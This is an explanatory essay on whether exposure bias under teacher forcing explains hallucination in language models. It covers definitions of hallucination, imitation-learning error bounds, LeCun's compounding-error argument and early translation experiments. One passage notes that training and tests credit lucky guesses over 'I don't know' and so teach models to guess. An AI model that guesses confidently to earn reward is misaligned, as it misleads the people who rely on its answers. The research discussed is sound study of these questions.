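# Hallucination in language models as a distribution shift: does exposure bias explain it?

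## What hallucination, teacher forcing and distribution shift are

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Some of what it writes is false but as fluent as the rest, and researchers call these false statements hallucinations. One of the older explanations for them is exposure bias. A model learns to continue text that people wrote, but in use it has to continue its own, and it may do that badly. The idea dates from 2015, and researchers still use it. Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* that the usual way of training models blinds them to their own errors and so leads to "cascading hallucinations".

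### Falsehood, unfaithfulness and the word itself

A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or that its source does not support. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to any passage in a summary that the document did not support, even if the passage was true. As models became more capable, the word came to cover false claims about the world.

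A summary is unfaithful to its source if it says a company beat analysts' forecasts when the article says the company missed them. A claim can also be false when there is no source to compare it with, as when a model is asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and names Haruki Murakami instead of Jon Fosse. An answer can even be true but unfaithful to its source. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is given a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Surveys such as Alansari and Luqman (2025), *Large Language Models Hallucination*, also separate intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which add something that can't be confirmed from the source.

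Early work linking exposure bias to hallucination measured unfaithful translations, but a chatbot answering a factual question often has no source text. What causes one kind of hallucination may therefore not cause the other.

Researchers use "hallucination" more loosely than these definitions suggest. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They propose separating hallucination from expressed uncertainty, which includes abstention, where a model declines to answer or says it does not know. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that the two should be separate, and four said their own work had separated them.

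Some writers would rather not use the word "hallucination". In psychiatry it means a sensory experience without an outside stimulus, and Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that language models have no sensory experiences. They prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for producing wrong details without recognising them as wrong, though they admit that fewer people know it. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), guidance from the US standards agency, uses "confabulation" for confidently stated false content and for output that departs from the prompt. The clinical analogy is limited because, according to *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, humans and models behave similarly in this respect but differ in mechanism. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* that "hallucination"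 makes models look deranged when they are guessing, as a student does in an exam.

Researchers have also given "confabulation" nearly opposite technical meanings. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses it for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, such as when a model names the right drug target on one run and a wrong one on the next. Kim and colleagues reserve it for errors that persist through every rephrasing and every change of sampling settings, and they call an error that disappears on a second run a "semantic illusion". Used loosely, "hallucination" and "confabulation" mean the same thing, but "hallucination", the older term, at least doesn't imply anything about whether the model could have answered correctly.

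### Learning from true text, writing from its own

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The prefix is all the text that comes before the next token, including the user's question, any documents supplied and whatever the model has written so far. For a given prefix, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In autoregressive generation, a program picks a token using those probabilities, appends it to the prefix and runs the model again.

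Training works on finished human text. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole text $w_1, \dots, w_T$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Taking the negative logarithm turns that product into a sum, and training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make the sum as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

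Everything to the right of the bar is true text, so no term measures how the model would continue after one of its own mistakes. Teacher forcing means training the model to make each prediction from the true preceding text, never from its own output. Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, points out that this follows directly from combining autoregressive models with the aim of making the training text as likely as possible.

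Suppose a half-trained model is learning from the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra, an inland city", with each word counted as one token. After "is", it gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.6 and "Canberra" 0.3. The training loss at this step is −log 0.3, about 1.2, and the update makes "Canberra" somewhat more likely. The next prediction then starts from "Canberra", even though the model gave "Sydney" a higher probability. When the model is in use, there is no true sentence to supply the next word, so if the program takes the most probable token, "Sydney" goes into the prefix and stays there.

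| Token to predict | Prefix in training | Prefix in use |
|---|---|---|
| the name of the city | The capital of Australia is | The capital of Australia is |
| the article | The capital of Australia is Canberra, | The capital of Australia is Sydney, |
| the adjective | The capital of Australia is Canberra, an | The capital of Australia is Sydney, a |
| the noun | The capital of Australia is Canberra, an inland | The capital of Australia is Sydney, a coastal |

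The prefixes in the top row are identical even if the model wrote the right-hand one, so authorship alone makes no difference. A difference could arise because a model's text as a whole contains sequences that human text rarely or never contains.

### Exposure bias and domain shift

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, described this mismatch without naming it. They worried that an early mistake becomes input for the next step and may put the model in a situation that did not occur in training, where it makes further mistakes. Later that year Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, called the mismatch exposure bias, because training exposes the model only to real text and never to its own predictions. Others also use the name for the damage the mismatch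 causes, and Schmidt complains that people treat teacher forcing (the cause, if there is one) and exposure bias (the symptom) as interchangeable. A workable definition of exposure bias is the difference between human-written prefixes in training and model-written prefixes in use, together with the loss of quality that this difference causes.

A network can make many more errors when it runs on its own outputs. Bengio and colleagues trained a network to label short frames of recorded speech. It mislabelled 15.0% of frames when given the true previous label at each step, and 46.0% when using its own labels. The figures come from different sets of recordings (validation and test), so the gap is only approximate. The task was also unusually likely to produce a large gap, because neighbouring frames often share a label. A network that always receives the true previous label can do well by repeating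 it and making too little use of the sound. Ordinary prose offers fewer shortcuts of that kind.

In principle the gap could also be zero. A model that exactly matched the distribution of its training text would generate text with the same distribution, so its own prefixes would be like those it was trained on. Schmidt concludes that exposure bias is a failure of generalisation, not an inevitable product of teacher forcing. Real models deviate slightly from the training distribution, and it is an open question how much these deviations matter, including whether they compound as the text grows.

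Exposure bias is a special case of distribution shift, which is any difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use. Another case is domain shift, in which the question or source text is unfamiliar, so the shift is present before the model writes anything. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained a German–English system on medical texts and then gave it other material, including verses of the Koran. The system translated a verse telling the listener not to heed those who deny the truth as "Do not drive or use machines".

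That output could involve both shifts. The strange source sentence makes a bad start likely, and after writing "Do not", the system may rely on its own medical-sounding English and neglect the German. Wang and Sennrich hypothesised that exposure bias makes domain shift worse in this way. We can't tell from a single bad translation how much each shift contributed.

### Where the false claim comes from

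Discussions of exposure bias often fail to distinguish errors with different causes. If someone asks for the capital of Australia and the model's answer begins with "Sydney", exposure bias cannot be responsible, because the prefix contained no text generated by the model. This is a first error, meaning the first false claim in an answer, but first errors can also come later. A biography may be correct for four paragraphs before it gives a wrong date, and by then the prefix is mostly the model's own text, which might have contributed to the error.

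Suppose a model answers, "Canberra is the capital, and the capital is Canberra, and Canberra is the capital city, founded in 1788." The date is wrong, because Canberra was founded in 1913 and 1788 is Sydney's date. Everything before the date is true, so the error does not follow from an earlier false claim. People seldom write in loops like this, so teacher forcing rarely trains a model to continue them. Schmidt cites evidence that neural text generators give such repetitions far too much probability. If the same model gets the date right after a normal sentence about Canberra, then the oddness of its own text caused the error, which is exposure bias in the strict sense.

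Another answer is "Sydney is the capital of Australia, so the federal parliament sits in Sydney." The claim about parliament is a later error, meaning a false claim that comes after the first one, and it is a sensible inference from the claim that Sydney is the capital. *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG* (2026), a paper on systems that pass text through several model steps, describes such output as "conditionally correct", because each step is right given the corrupted context it received.

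A model could make the same error if a person had written the false premise. In the case study in *From Passive Response to Proactive Correction* (2026), models follow mistakes in the user's question to a wrong answer. In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) planted false statements, such as that Sydney is Australia's capital, among unrelated true ones and then asked about them. Every transformer (the standard design for language models) they tested with at least 410 million parameters repeated the falsehood in at least 94.6% of the longer texts. Their prompts included worked examples that asked for answers drawn only from the text, so much of this repetition may come from following instructions. Even so, a model can carry forward a falsehood that a person wrote, so a chain of consistent false claims is not by itself evidence of exposure bias. The false premise may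 even resemble the model's training text, since people make the mistake about Sydney too.

### Replacing the prefix

The explanation does make a prediction that researchers can check. Keep the model fixed, take away the prefix it wrote, put true or human-written text in its place, and see whether errors fall. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, did this with a model trained on Wikipedia articles. They had it continue real passages, its own samples, real passages with the words shuffled, and random words. One of their measures compares the model's probabilities for the next word with the correct ones, using a distance $D$, and takes a ratio:

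$$\text{exposure bias} = \frac{\text{average } D \text{ after the model's own prefixes}}{\text{average } D \text{ after human prefixes}}$$

A value of 1 means that the model predicts as well from its own text as from human text. The correct probabilities for human language are unknown, so for this measure they first used an existing model in place of the human source. Their transformer's ratios were about 1.01 or 1.02. This effect is small, and the test measures how closely text resembles real text, not whether its claims are true.

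*Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) makes the comparison for a small model that learns to imitate a larger one. It adds up the mismatch between the two models' predictions token by token, once along reference answers and once along the small model's own. The gap between the totals widens with length, but it would widen even if the extra error per token stayed constant, so it does not show that errors lead to further errors.

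A more serious complication for hallucination is that replacing a model's false text with a true human passage changes both content and style, so either change could cause a fall in errors. Narrower replacements help separate the two effects.

| Replacement | What changes | What fewer errors would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| True human text for the model's false text | Content and style | Something in the old prefix did harm |
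| A human wording of the same claims | Style only | Exposure bias in the strict sense |
| The same text with its false fact corrected | Mainly content | Later claims depended on the false one |

Sadi and colleagues add two controls. In one, they replace the first wrong fact with a different wrong fact, to check whether the correction helps because it is true or just because it changes the text. In the other, they ask for the fact on its own, to see whether the model could supply it without an earlier answer interfering.

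There are three main alternatives to exposure bias as an explanation of hallucination. The first is that a model treats its own text as evidence. After writing that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it continues as a document containing that sentence plausibly would, even if the prefix is familiar. The second is that some facts are too rare or too arbitrary to learn from the training text, so the model is likely to err as soon as a question calls for one. The third is that later training and developers' tests give credit for a lucky guess but none for "I don't know", which teaches models to guess.

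## The argument that errors compound when a model reads its own output

The mathematics behind exposure bias comes from research on machines that learn by copying people, such as cars that learn to steer from recordings of human drivers. A small steering error can put the car at an angle that never occurs in the recordings. The car has no example of how to recover, so its next steering command is worse. In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) argued that a language model reading its own output has the same problem, and they applied the bounds already proved for such machines to text generation.

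### Teacher forcing is behaviour cloning

Imitation learning, the field that produced those bounds, treats a task as a series of decisions. At each step the learner is in some state and takes an action, which leads to a new state. A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state, and the goal is to learn a policy that behaves like an expert's. Text generation fits this description if the state is the prefix, the action is the next token and the policy is the language model. Appending the token gives the new state. The expert, written $o$ below, is whatever process produced the training text.

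Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to imitate. Someone records the expert at work, and the learner trains to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. For a sequence of $T$ steps, the loss is

$$L_{\text{cloning}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{s_t \sim \text{expert}}\left[\ell(s_t)\right]$$

where $\ell(s)$ measures how far the learner's choice in state $s$ departs from the expert's. Arora and colleagues use the average gap between the two log-probabilities:

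$$\ell(s) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim o(\cdot \mid s)}\left[\log o(w \mid s) - \log p_\theta(w \mid s)\right]$$

The first term in the bracket does not depend on the model. The second, averaged over the training text, is the ordinary teacher-forcing loss. The two losses therefore differ only by a constant, so the same model minimises both.

When the model is in use, one thing in the formula changes:

$$L_{\text{use}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{s_t \sim \text{model}}\left[\ell(s_t)\right]$$

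The prefixes now come from the model's own writing. The expert's loss is zero under this definition, so $L_{\text{use}}$ is also the model's regret, which is how much worse the model does than the expert over the whole text.

### Between half a mistake and 250

Ross and Bagnell worked out in 2010 how much the two losses can differ. Their argument is easiest to follow if the expert has one right action in each state and each mistake adds 1 to the learner's loss. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the chance of a mistake at step $t$ when the expert chose all the earlier actions, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average of $\varepsilon_t$ over all $T$ steps.

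Until its first mistake, the learner has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in a state the expert would visit. The chance that the first mistake has happened by step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_t$. Training tells us nothing about what the learner does after that, so the proof assumes the worst, which is a mistake at every later step. The expected cost at step $t$ is then no more than $\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_t$, and that sum can't exceed $T\varepsilon$. Adding up $T$ such steps gives $T^2\varepsilon$. If mistakes do no further harm, the total is only $T\varepsilon$. Arora and colleagues write the result for text as

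$$T\varepsilon \;\le\; \text{regret} \;\le\; T^2\varepsilon$$

Suppose a model makes a mistake on one token in a thousand when it reads human text ($\varepsilon = 0.001$), and it writes 500 tokens. The lower figure is 500 × 0.001, or half a mistake per text. The upper figure is 500 × 500 × 0.001, or 250 mistakes, which is half of its tokens. Ordinary testing measures only $\varepsilon$, so the result would be the same in both cases. This is why Arora and colleagues distrust perplexity, the standard score for language models, which averages prediction error over human-written text.

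The average reaches 250 only if all of the risk falls on the first token, with a 50% chance of error there and none later while the prefix is clean. A steady risk of 0.001 per token gives a smaller worst case. The model then has a 39% chance of making a mistake somewhere in 500 tokens, and if every token after the first mistake is also wrong, it makes about 107 mistakes on average, still over 200 times the lower figure. A model comes near this only if it performs terribly on prefixes containing a mistake and cannot return to normal ones. Such cases exist in theory, and Ross and Bagnell constructed one with only three states.

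The lower bound in the inequality is not guaranteed for text, because a model might generate passages that are easier to continue than human prose and do better on them than in training. The upper bound assumes a loss of at most 1 per token, but the log-probability gap that Arora and colleagues use has no maximum. The bounds are therefore safest when applied to the number of mistakes.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) derive the same result for conversations in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*. They treat each turn as a step and track the distance $\Delta_t$ between the conversations a model trained on and those it produces. Each turn adds at most its own deviation, so $\Delta_{t+1} \le \Delta_t + \varepsilon_t$, and summing over the conversation gives a bound that grows with the square of its length. Their example is a maths tutor that makes a small slip, faces a confused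 student unlike any in its flawless training logs, and then makes worse mistakes. They write that errors "compound quadratically", but the theorem gives only an upper bound, so errors in a real tutor may grow more slowly.

The classical theoretical remedy is DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011. The learner acts by its own policy, and the expert then labels the right action in every state the learner reached, including those that followed its mistakes. How much this helps depends on recoverability, $\mu$, the most loss that a single wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover with little added loss, the bound on DAgger's regret grows only linearly with the sequence length $T$. If one wrong action can cause loss at every remaining step, $\mu$ is as large as $T$ and the bound grows quadratically again.

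Whether text is recoverable depends on how it is scored. A competent writer who takes over after "The capital of Australia is Sydney" can add "or so many people think; it is Canberra", and the passage as a whole is fine. But the original sentence still counts as an error if the text may not contain any false statement, even one that is corrected immediately.

### LeCun's exponential

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, put forward a blunter argument at a New York University debate in 2023. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides of a Harvard lecture, gives it in a few lines. Every token has some probability $e$ of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, so for an answer of $n$ tokens

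$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

With $e$ = 0.01, a 100-token answer has a 37% chance of being correct, and a 500-token answer has a 0.7% chance. LeCun concluded that autoregressive models "are doomed" and can't be fixed without a major redesign. In posts about the debate, reproduced on the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("autoregressive LLMs always go wrong"), he conceded that more training can make $e$ smaller but insisted that it can't remove the problem. He was still making the same case in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

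The formula contains no exposure bias, though people often cite it as a statement of exposure bias. It assumes that the risk of a mistake at each token is the same however much of the prefix the model wrote. Such a model makes $ne$ mistakes on average, which is the lower end of the imitation-learning bound, where errors don't compound. The formula is exponential because an answer with even one mistake is scored as wrong. Similarly, a typist who never looks back at the copy is less likely to copy a long document perfectly than a short one, even though earlier typos don't cause later ones.

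In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) lists the formula's assumptions: a constant error rate, independent errors, and no recovery after a wrong step. Miranda writes that the algebra is right and that the dispute is over whether real systems satisfy these assumptions.

Whether errors are independent matters less than the debate suggests. If $e_t$ is the chance of leaving the correct set at token $t$, given that the text was still inside it, then by the chain rule the probability of a correct answer is exactly $(1-e_1)(1-e_2)\cdots(1-e_n)$, even if errors are not independent. This probability falls exponentially only if the risk stays up as the text gets longer, which is doubtful for factual claims. Most tokens in an answer about Canberra are words like "the" and "of", or the second half of a name that the first half has already settled. *Beyond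 Exponential Decay* (2025) therefore divides tokens by how much they depend on distant parts of the text, instead of giving them all one error rate. If a 500-token answer has only 20 places where the model could go wrong, each with a 1% chance of error, its chance of being correct is 82%.

Independence does matter if $e$ is an average over all tokens, including those after a mistake. An average of 1% over 500 tokens means five mistakes per answer on average. If the mistakes are independent, fewer than one answer in a hundred has none. If they all fall in one answer out of ten, with 50 mistakes each, nine answers in ten are perfect. So at the same average rate, more answers can be entirely correct when errors make later errors more likely. LeCun has conceded some of this, calling independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman (cited in Sawtell-Rickson, 2025, *Autoregressive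 Errors are Independent?*).

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple model of compounding, in which the failure rate at each step equals a baseline $\bar q$ plus a small multiple $c$ of the sum of all earlier failure rates. The rate at step $t$ is then about $\bar q(1+c)^{t-1}$. With the illustrative values $\bar q$ = 0.001 and $c$ = 0.01, the failure rate climbs from 0.1% at the first token to about 14% at the 500th. The paper offers the model only as a rough picture, without fitting it to data, and the formula breaks down once the predicted rate reaches 1.

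| Effect of a mistake on later tokens | Average mistakes in 500 tokens | Chance of no mistake at all |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 61% |
| Later failure rates rise slightly ($c$ = 0.01) | about 14 | 61% |
| Every later token is wrong | about 107 | 61% |

The right-hand column is the same throughout because it depends only on the risk of a first error, which is also what LeCun's formula describes. The quadratic bound is about later errors, and someone could accept either the formula or the bound and reject the other.

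The assumption that a model never recovers has drawn the most criticism. In the discussion under the forum post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, one commenter calls LeCun "trivially wrong" because models that reason step by step can write down a wrong answer and then correct it. The probability of a correct final answer can therefore rise as the text gets longer. Miranda suggests replacing the exponential with a process that moves between two conditions, on track and off track. If at each step a model has a 1% chance of going off track and, once off, a 20% chance of getting back, it spends about 95% of a long text on track, whatever the length. Miranda proposes fitting both the exponential and this process to systems with a strict checker, such as software that verifies mathematical proofs, since a checker lets the system discard a bad step and try again.

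Whether a model can recover from an error depends on what counts as a correct answer. LeCun's slide shows a small tree of correct answers inside the much larger tree of possible token sequences. If a correct answer must contain no false statements, leaving the small tree is permanent by definition, because later tokens can't remove earlier ones. If it only has to reach the right conclusion, a draft with an error can still be the start of a correct answer. The second standard suits a maths problem, but the first is closer to what a reader needs from a biography they will skim for a date.

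### Drifting out of distribution

A commenter in the same forum discussion gave a version of LeCun's argument that drops the formula and does concern exposure bias. In this version, a model continues its prefix as though people had written it, but each token it adds makes that slightly less true. When ChatGPT annotates a chess game, for example, it may at some point write that the queen has been captured when it hasn't. Chess books don't contain that mistake, so the model is now continuing a kind of text it has never seen, and its moves make less and less sense. To prevent this, the commenter argues, one would need to use DAgger with human corrections to model errors on every subject, in a dataset many times larger than the internet.

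He supports this with a calculation. If the model's choice of each token differs from the human distribution by even a small fixed amount, the difference adds up over a long text until the whole is of a kind that people would almost never write. He infers that a model must generalise far beyond its training data to write anything long and sensible.

The post's author accepts the drift but rejects the conclusion, because almost any two processes that produce long sequences will drift apart in this sense. Someone who writes "big" slightly more often than other people do will, over a whole book, produce a text that is statistically unmistakable, though no sentence in it need be worse for that. The author's test is whether the next step makes sense given the previous ones. I think the author is right about the calculation, which shows that long outputs become distinguishable from human ones but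 not that they become wrong. The chess example is harder to dismiss. The same commenter later tried the game with GPT-4, which played legal and decent moves until about move 30, when it lost track of the board. Better models delay the collapse, but a single game can't show whether GPT-4 failed because of an earlier mistake in its own text or because the position had become hard to track.

Research on long mechanical tasks is ambiguous in the same way. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy on repetitive tasks drops sharply at lengths of roughly 10 to 300 items, far short of the models' context windows. It describes the drop with a model from physics in which errors at different positions reinforce one another. But the physics model lets positions influence each other in both directions, while in generation a later token can't affect an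 earlier one. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, explain similar failures by small inaccuracies in attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens. These add up until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. A formula with two adjustable numbers matched the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on a variety of tasks, with some deviations. Such inaccuracies could build up even when every earlier token is correct, so a fall in accuracy with length is weak evidence that a model's earlier mistakes are causing later ones.

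### If the model can match its teacher

A model that matches its training distribution exactly has none of these problems, which is why Schmidt calls exposure bias a failure of generalisation. The standard test of a language model can't detect that failure. It scores a model on the probability the model gives to a held-out set of real sentences. Probability given to any other sentence lowers the score equally, whether the sentence is a good one that happens not to be in the set or a phrase repeated three times. The failure must therefore be defined by some measure other than likelihood, and people who complain of exposure bias usually don't state that measure. Schmidt regards the proposed cures, such as mixing a model's own predictions into its training prefixes, as forms of regularisation, meaning ways to stop a model from fitting its training text too closely.

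A real model imitates its training distribution imperfectly, and the quadratic bound multiplies even a small error by a very large number. This raises the question of how close the imitation must be before the length of the output stops mattering.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give a surprisingly favourable answer. They show that behaviour cloning with log loss, the loss that language models use, can avoid any growth with length. For an expert who always takes the same action in the same state, the learner's shortfall is, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

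$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of complete expert sequences in the training data, $R$ is the largest total reward a sequence can earn, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can choose from. The length of the sequence does not appear. If the logarithm comes to 20 and there are 100,000 training sequences, the bound is 0.16% of the maximum reward, for 500 tokens or 5,000. (A crude count for a network with billions of parameters would put the logarithm in the billions, so the formula is a guide to how regret scales and not a way to calculate it for a real model.)

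Foster and colleagues' proof uses the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert anywhere in a sequence, rather than how often it errs per step. The two follow the same path until they first disagree, so this probability is the same whichever of them is in control. The proof therefore doesn't need to convert an error rate on the expert's states into one on the learner's. After a disagreement the learner can lose at most $R$, and the proof assumes it loses the full amount. Log loss suits this approach because the log-probabilities of the tokens add up to the log-probability of the sequence, so training a model token by token also fits it to whole sequences.

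Ross and Bagnell's inequality still holds. If we know only the average error per token, the total error can, in the worst case, grow with the square of the sequence's length. Foster and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, training also keeps the chance of a disagreement anywhere in the sequence low, which is a stronger property than a low average error.

The most demanding condition is that the class of policies must contain the expert's policy. For a language model, some setting of its parameters would have to reproduce the distribution of human text exactly. The class must also not become more complex as sequences get longer. Sharing parameters across steps usually ensures this, and transformers apply the same parameters at every position. If each step had its own parameters, the number of possible policies would multiply with each step and the dependence on length would return.

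The total reward must also stay bounded, as it does when a reader gives the whole answer a mark between 0 and 1. If the score counts every token or every false claim, $R$ grows with length, and the bound grows in proportion to length rather than to its square.

Human writers also vary in how they continue a sentence, so they resemble an expert who chooses at random. For such an expert, the bound on regret shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, so halving it takes about four times the data. If the score also grows with length, the number of training sequences needed can rise with the square of the length. Foster and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this growth in the worst case, even one that consults the expert as DAgger does. An algorithm can avoid it if no single action changes the expected outcome by much.

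Their results show that DAgger has less to offer than people had supposed. With parameter sharing and an expert inside the class, no method that consults the expert can beat plain cloning in general, though DAgger can still win in particular cases. They construct a two-step example in which the expert's first move is extremely complicated and the second is simple. A cloning algorithm has to learn the complicated move, while DAgger can get it wrong and learn the easy correction. They call the example somewhat contrived, but an essay has a somewhat similar structure, since fixing a bad opening is often easier than writing a brilliant one.

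The experiments in the paper mostly agree with the theory. When a learner copied an expert controlling a simulated walking figure or playing the Atari game BeamRider, its regret stayed roughly flat or fell as the task grew from 50 to 500 steps. In the language task, however, regret rose as the strings got longer, with the number of training sequences fixed. Foster and colleagues trained a small transformer to complete strings of three kinds of bracket so that every bracket closed in the right order, then trained a second transformer of the same design on the first one's output. The second transformer received a reward of 1 for a valid string and 0 otherwise.

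They attribute this to the task. Longer strings require a more complex expert, so the class of policies has to grow and the theory no longer guarantees a flat line. They computed a rough measure of complexity from the expert's weights, and it increased with length too. This fits their explanation, but both quantities could also rise with length if errors were compounding. Brackets are a harsh test because once a square bracket closes a round one, nothing the model adds can make the string valid, whereas prose nearly always leaves room for a correction.

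### If it can't

Language models probably don't meet the condition that the class contains the expert. Human text comes from a vast number of people with different knowledge and purposes, and it is very unlikely that any setting of a finite network reproduces its distribution exactly. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) examine the case where no setting does, which they call misspecification, and find that the growth with length returns.

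They compare the trained model with the best one available in its class. Let $D^2$ be the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how different two distributions over whole texts are. With unlimited data, one would like a guarantee of the form

$$D^2(\text{trained model}, \text{expert}) \;\le\; C \cdot D^2(\text{best available model}, \text{expert})$$

with $C$ close to 1. For next-token prediction with log loss, they prove that $C$ can grow in proportion to the length of the text. The class may contain a model within 0.001 of the expert, and training on 500-token texts may still select one whose distance is of the order of 0.5.

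Training can favor the worse of two models. Suppose each answer is 500 tokens long, and model A is perfect on 999 questions out of 1,000 but gives every correct token in the remaining answer a tenth of the probability it should. Its loss on that answer is 500 × log 10, or about 1,151, which averages to 1.15 per question. Model B is slightly off on every token, with a loss of 0.002 per token, or 1.0 per question. B therefore has the lower training loss, even though its small errors add up on every question when it writes its own answers, while A writes exactly like the expert on almost all of them.

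The data contain enough information to avoid this. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the ρ-estimator, a technique from statistics, keeps $C$ constant however long the text is. It compares candidate models by the probabilities they give to entire sequences, and limits how much any one sequence can affect the comparison. But it has to search for the model that does best against its strongest rival, which is impractical for anything large.

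Less demanding repairs achieve less. Splitting the data and cross-validating, or blending the expert's probabilities into the loss, removes some of the worst failures, but $C$ still grows roughly in proportion to length. Blending also requires knowing the expert's probabilities, which is possible when a small model learns from a large one but not when it learns from people. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that methods which fit a model one token at a time can't do fundamentally better than this, though their proof is limited in that it uses models with no parameter sharing and a best available model whose distance from the expert is exponentially small.

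To find out whether an entirely different algorithm could avoid this problem, they studied a simplified class of models in which fixed features of the prefix determine the next token's probabilities. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can bring $C$ close to constant in this class. A moderate improvement is still possible. When there are only two possible tokens, fitting the text in blocks of $K$ tokens reduces the factor from about $T$ to about $T/K$, but the computation required rises steeply with $K$. With blocks of five, a 500-token text would have a factor of around 100.

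This restores the argument that errors compound but doesn't show that they do in today's language models. These are worst cases, and a given network and its training text may be far from them. The guarantee is also uninformative if even the best available model is far from the expert, because multiplying a large distance by 500 gives a limit that any model would satisfy. Rohatgi and colleagues doubt that their notion of misspecification suits the training of language models on general text. They also leave open whether a learner that can consult the expert would get past the barrier.

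### Regret and truth

These bounds define a mistake as a departure from what the expert, the source of the training text, would have written, regardless of what is true. If the people who wrote the text believed that Sydney was Australia's capital, a model that wrote "Sydney" would incur no regret, and one that wrote "Canberra" would be making an error. Most departures don't affect factual accuracy at all, such as writing "large" where a person would have written "big".

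Foster and colleagues' result comes closest to covering truth, because it holds for any way of scoring a text, including one that gives 1 to an answer with no false claims and 0 to any other. If the conditions held, a well-trained model would produce false answers hardly more often than the people it learned from, on questions like those in the training data. This guarantee would not help with a question that those people would also have got wrong.

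For the model with an error rate of 0.001, the theoretical range runs from about half a mistake per 500 tokens, on average, to more than a hundred. Where a real model falls in that range depends on how much its error rate rises after a mistake and how often it recovers. Neither number can be derived from a proof, but researchers can measure both with prefix swaps like those of He and colleagues if they test several lengths and count false claims separately from odd phrasing.

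## Early experiments on exposure bias in translation and text generation

Between 2019 and 2022, several groups tried to measure how much a model's output worsens when it conditions on its own earlier text, and their results seem to conflict. Wang and Sennrich found that a training method meant to remove exposure bias also made a translation system hallucinate less. In open-ended text generation, one group replaced the model's words with human ones and saw almost no benefit, while another found that errors accumulated as the text grew.

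### A medical translator outside medicine

Wang and Sennrich trained their German–English transformer only on medical texts, then tested it on sentences from five domains: medicine, IT, law, the Koran and subtitles. Two native German speakers rated translations for fluency and adequacy, or how well the content matched the source. A translation counted as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but had nothing to do with the source. The raters gave the same adequacy label 82% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance.

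In the four unfamiliar domains, 35% of translations were hallucinations, compared with 2% in the medical domain. The figures were 33% and 1% for a second model trained with label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the correct token to all the others to make the model less confident.

Both models were trained with teacher forcing, and both had to continue their own output in every domain. If that were enough to cause hallucination, hallucinations would also have been common in the medical translations. Exposure bias can at most have worsened the effect of unfamiliar sentences.

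### Minimum risk training

To see whether it did, Wang and Sennrich trained each model further with minimum risk training, a method that *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (2015) had applied to neural translation systems. Teacher forcing raises the probability of each token in the reference translation. Minimum risk training instead has the model write several complete translations and scores each one against the reference. For a source sentence $x$ with reference $y$, it minimises

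$$\text{risk} = \sum_{\tilde y \in S(x)} \tilde P(\tilde y \mid x)\,\Delta(\tilde y, y)$$

Here $S(x)$ is the set of sampled translations (four in this experiment), and $\tilde P$ is the model's probability for each, rescaled so that the four probabilities add up to 1. The penalty $\Delta$ is 1 minus a smoothed BLEU score, which measures how many short word sequences the translation shares with the reference.

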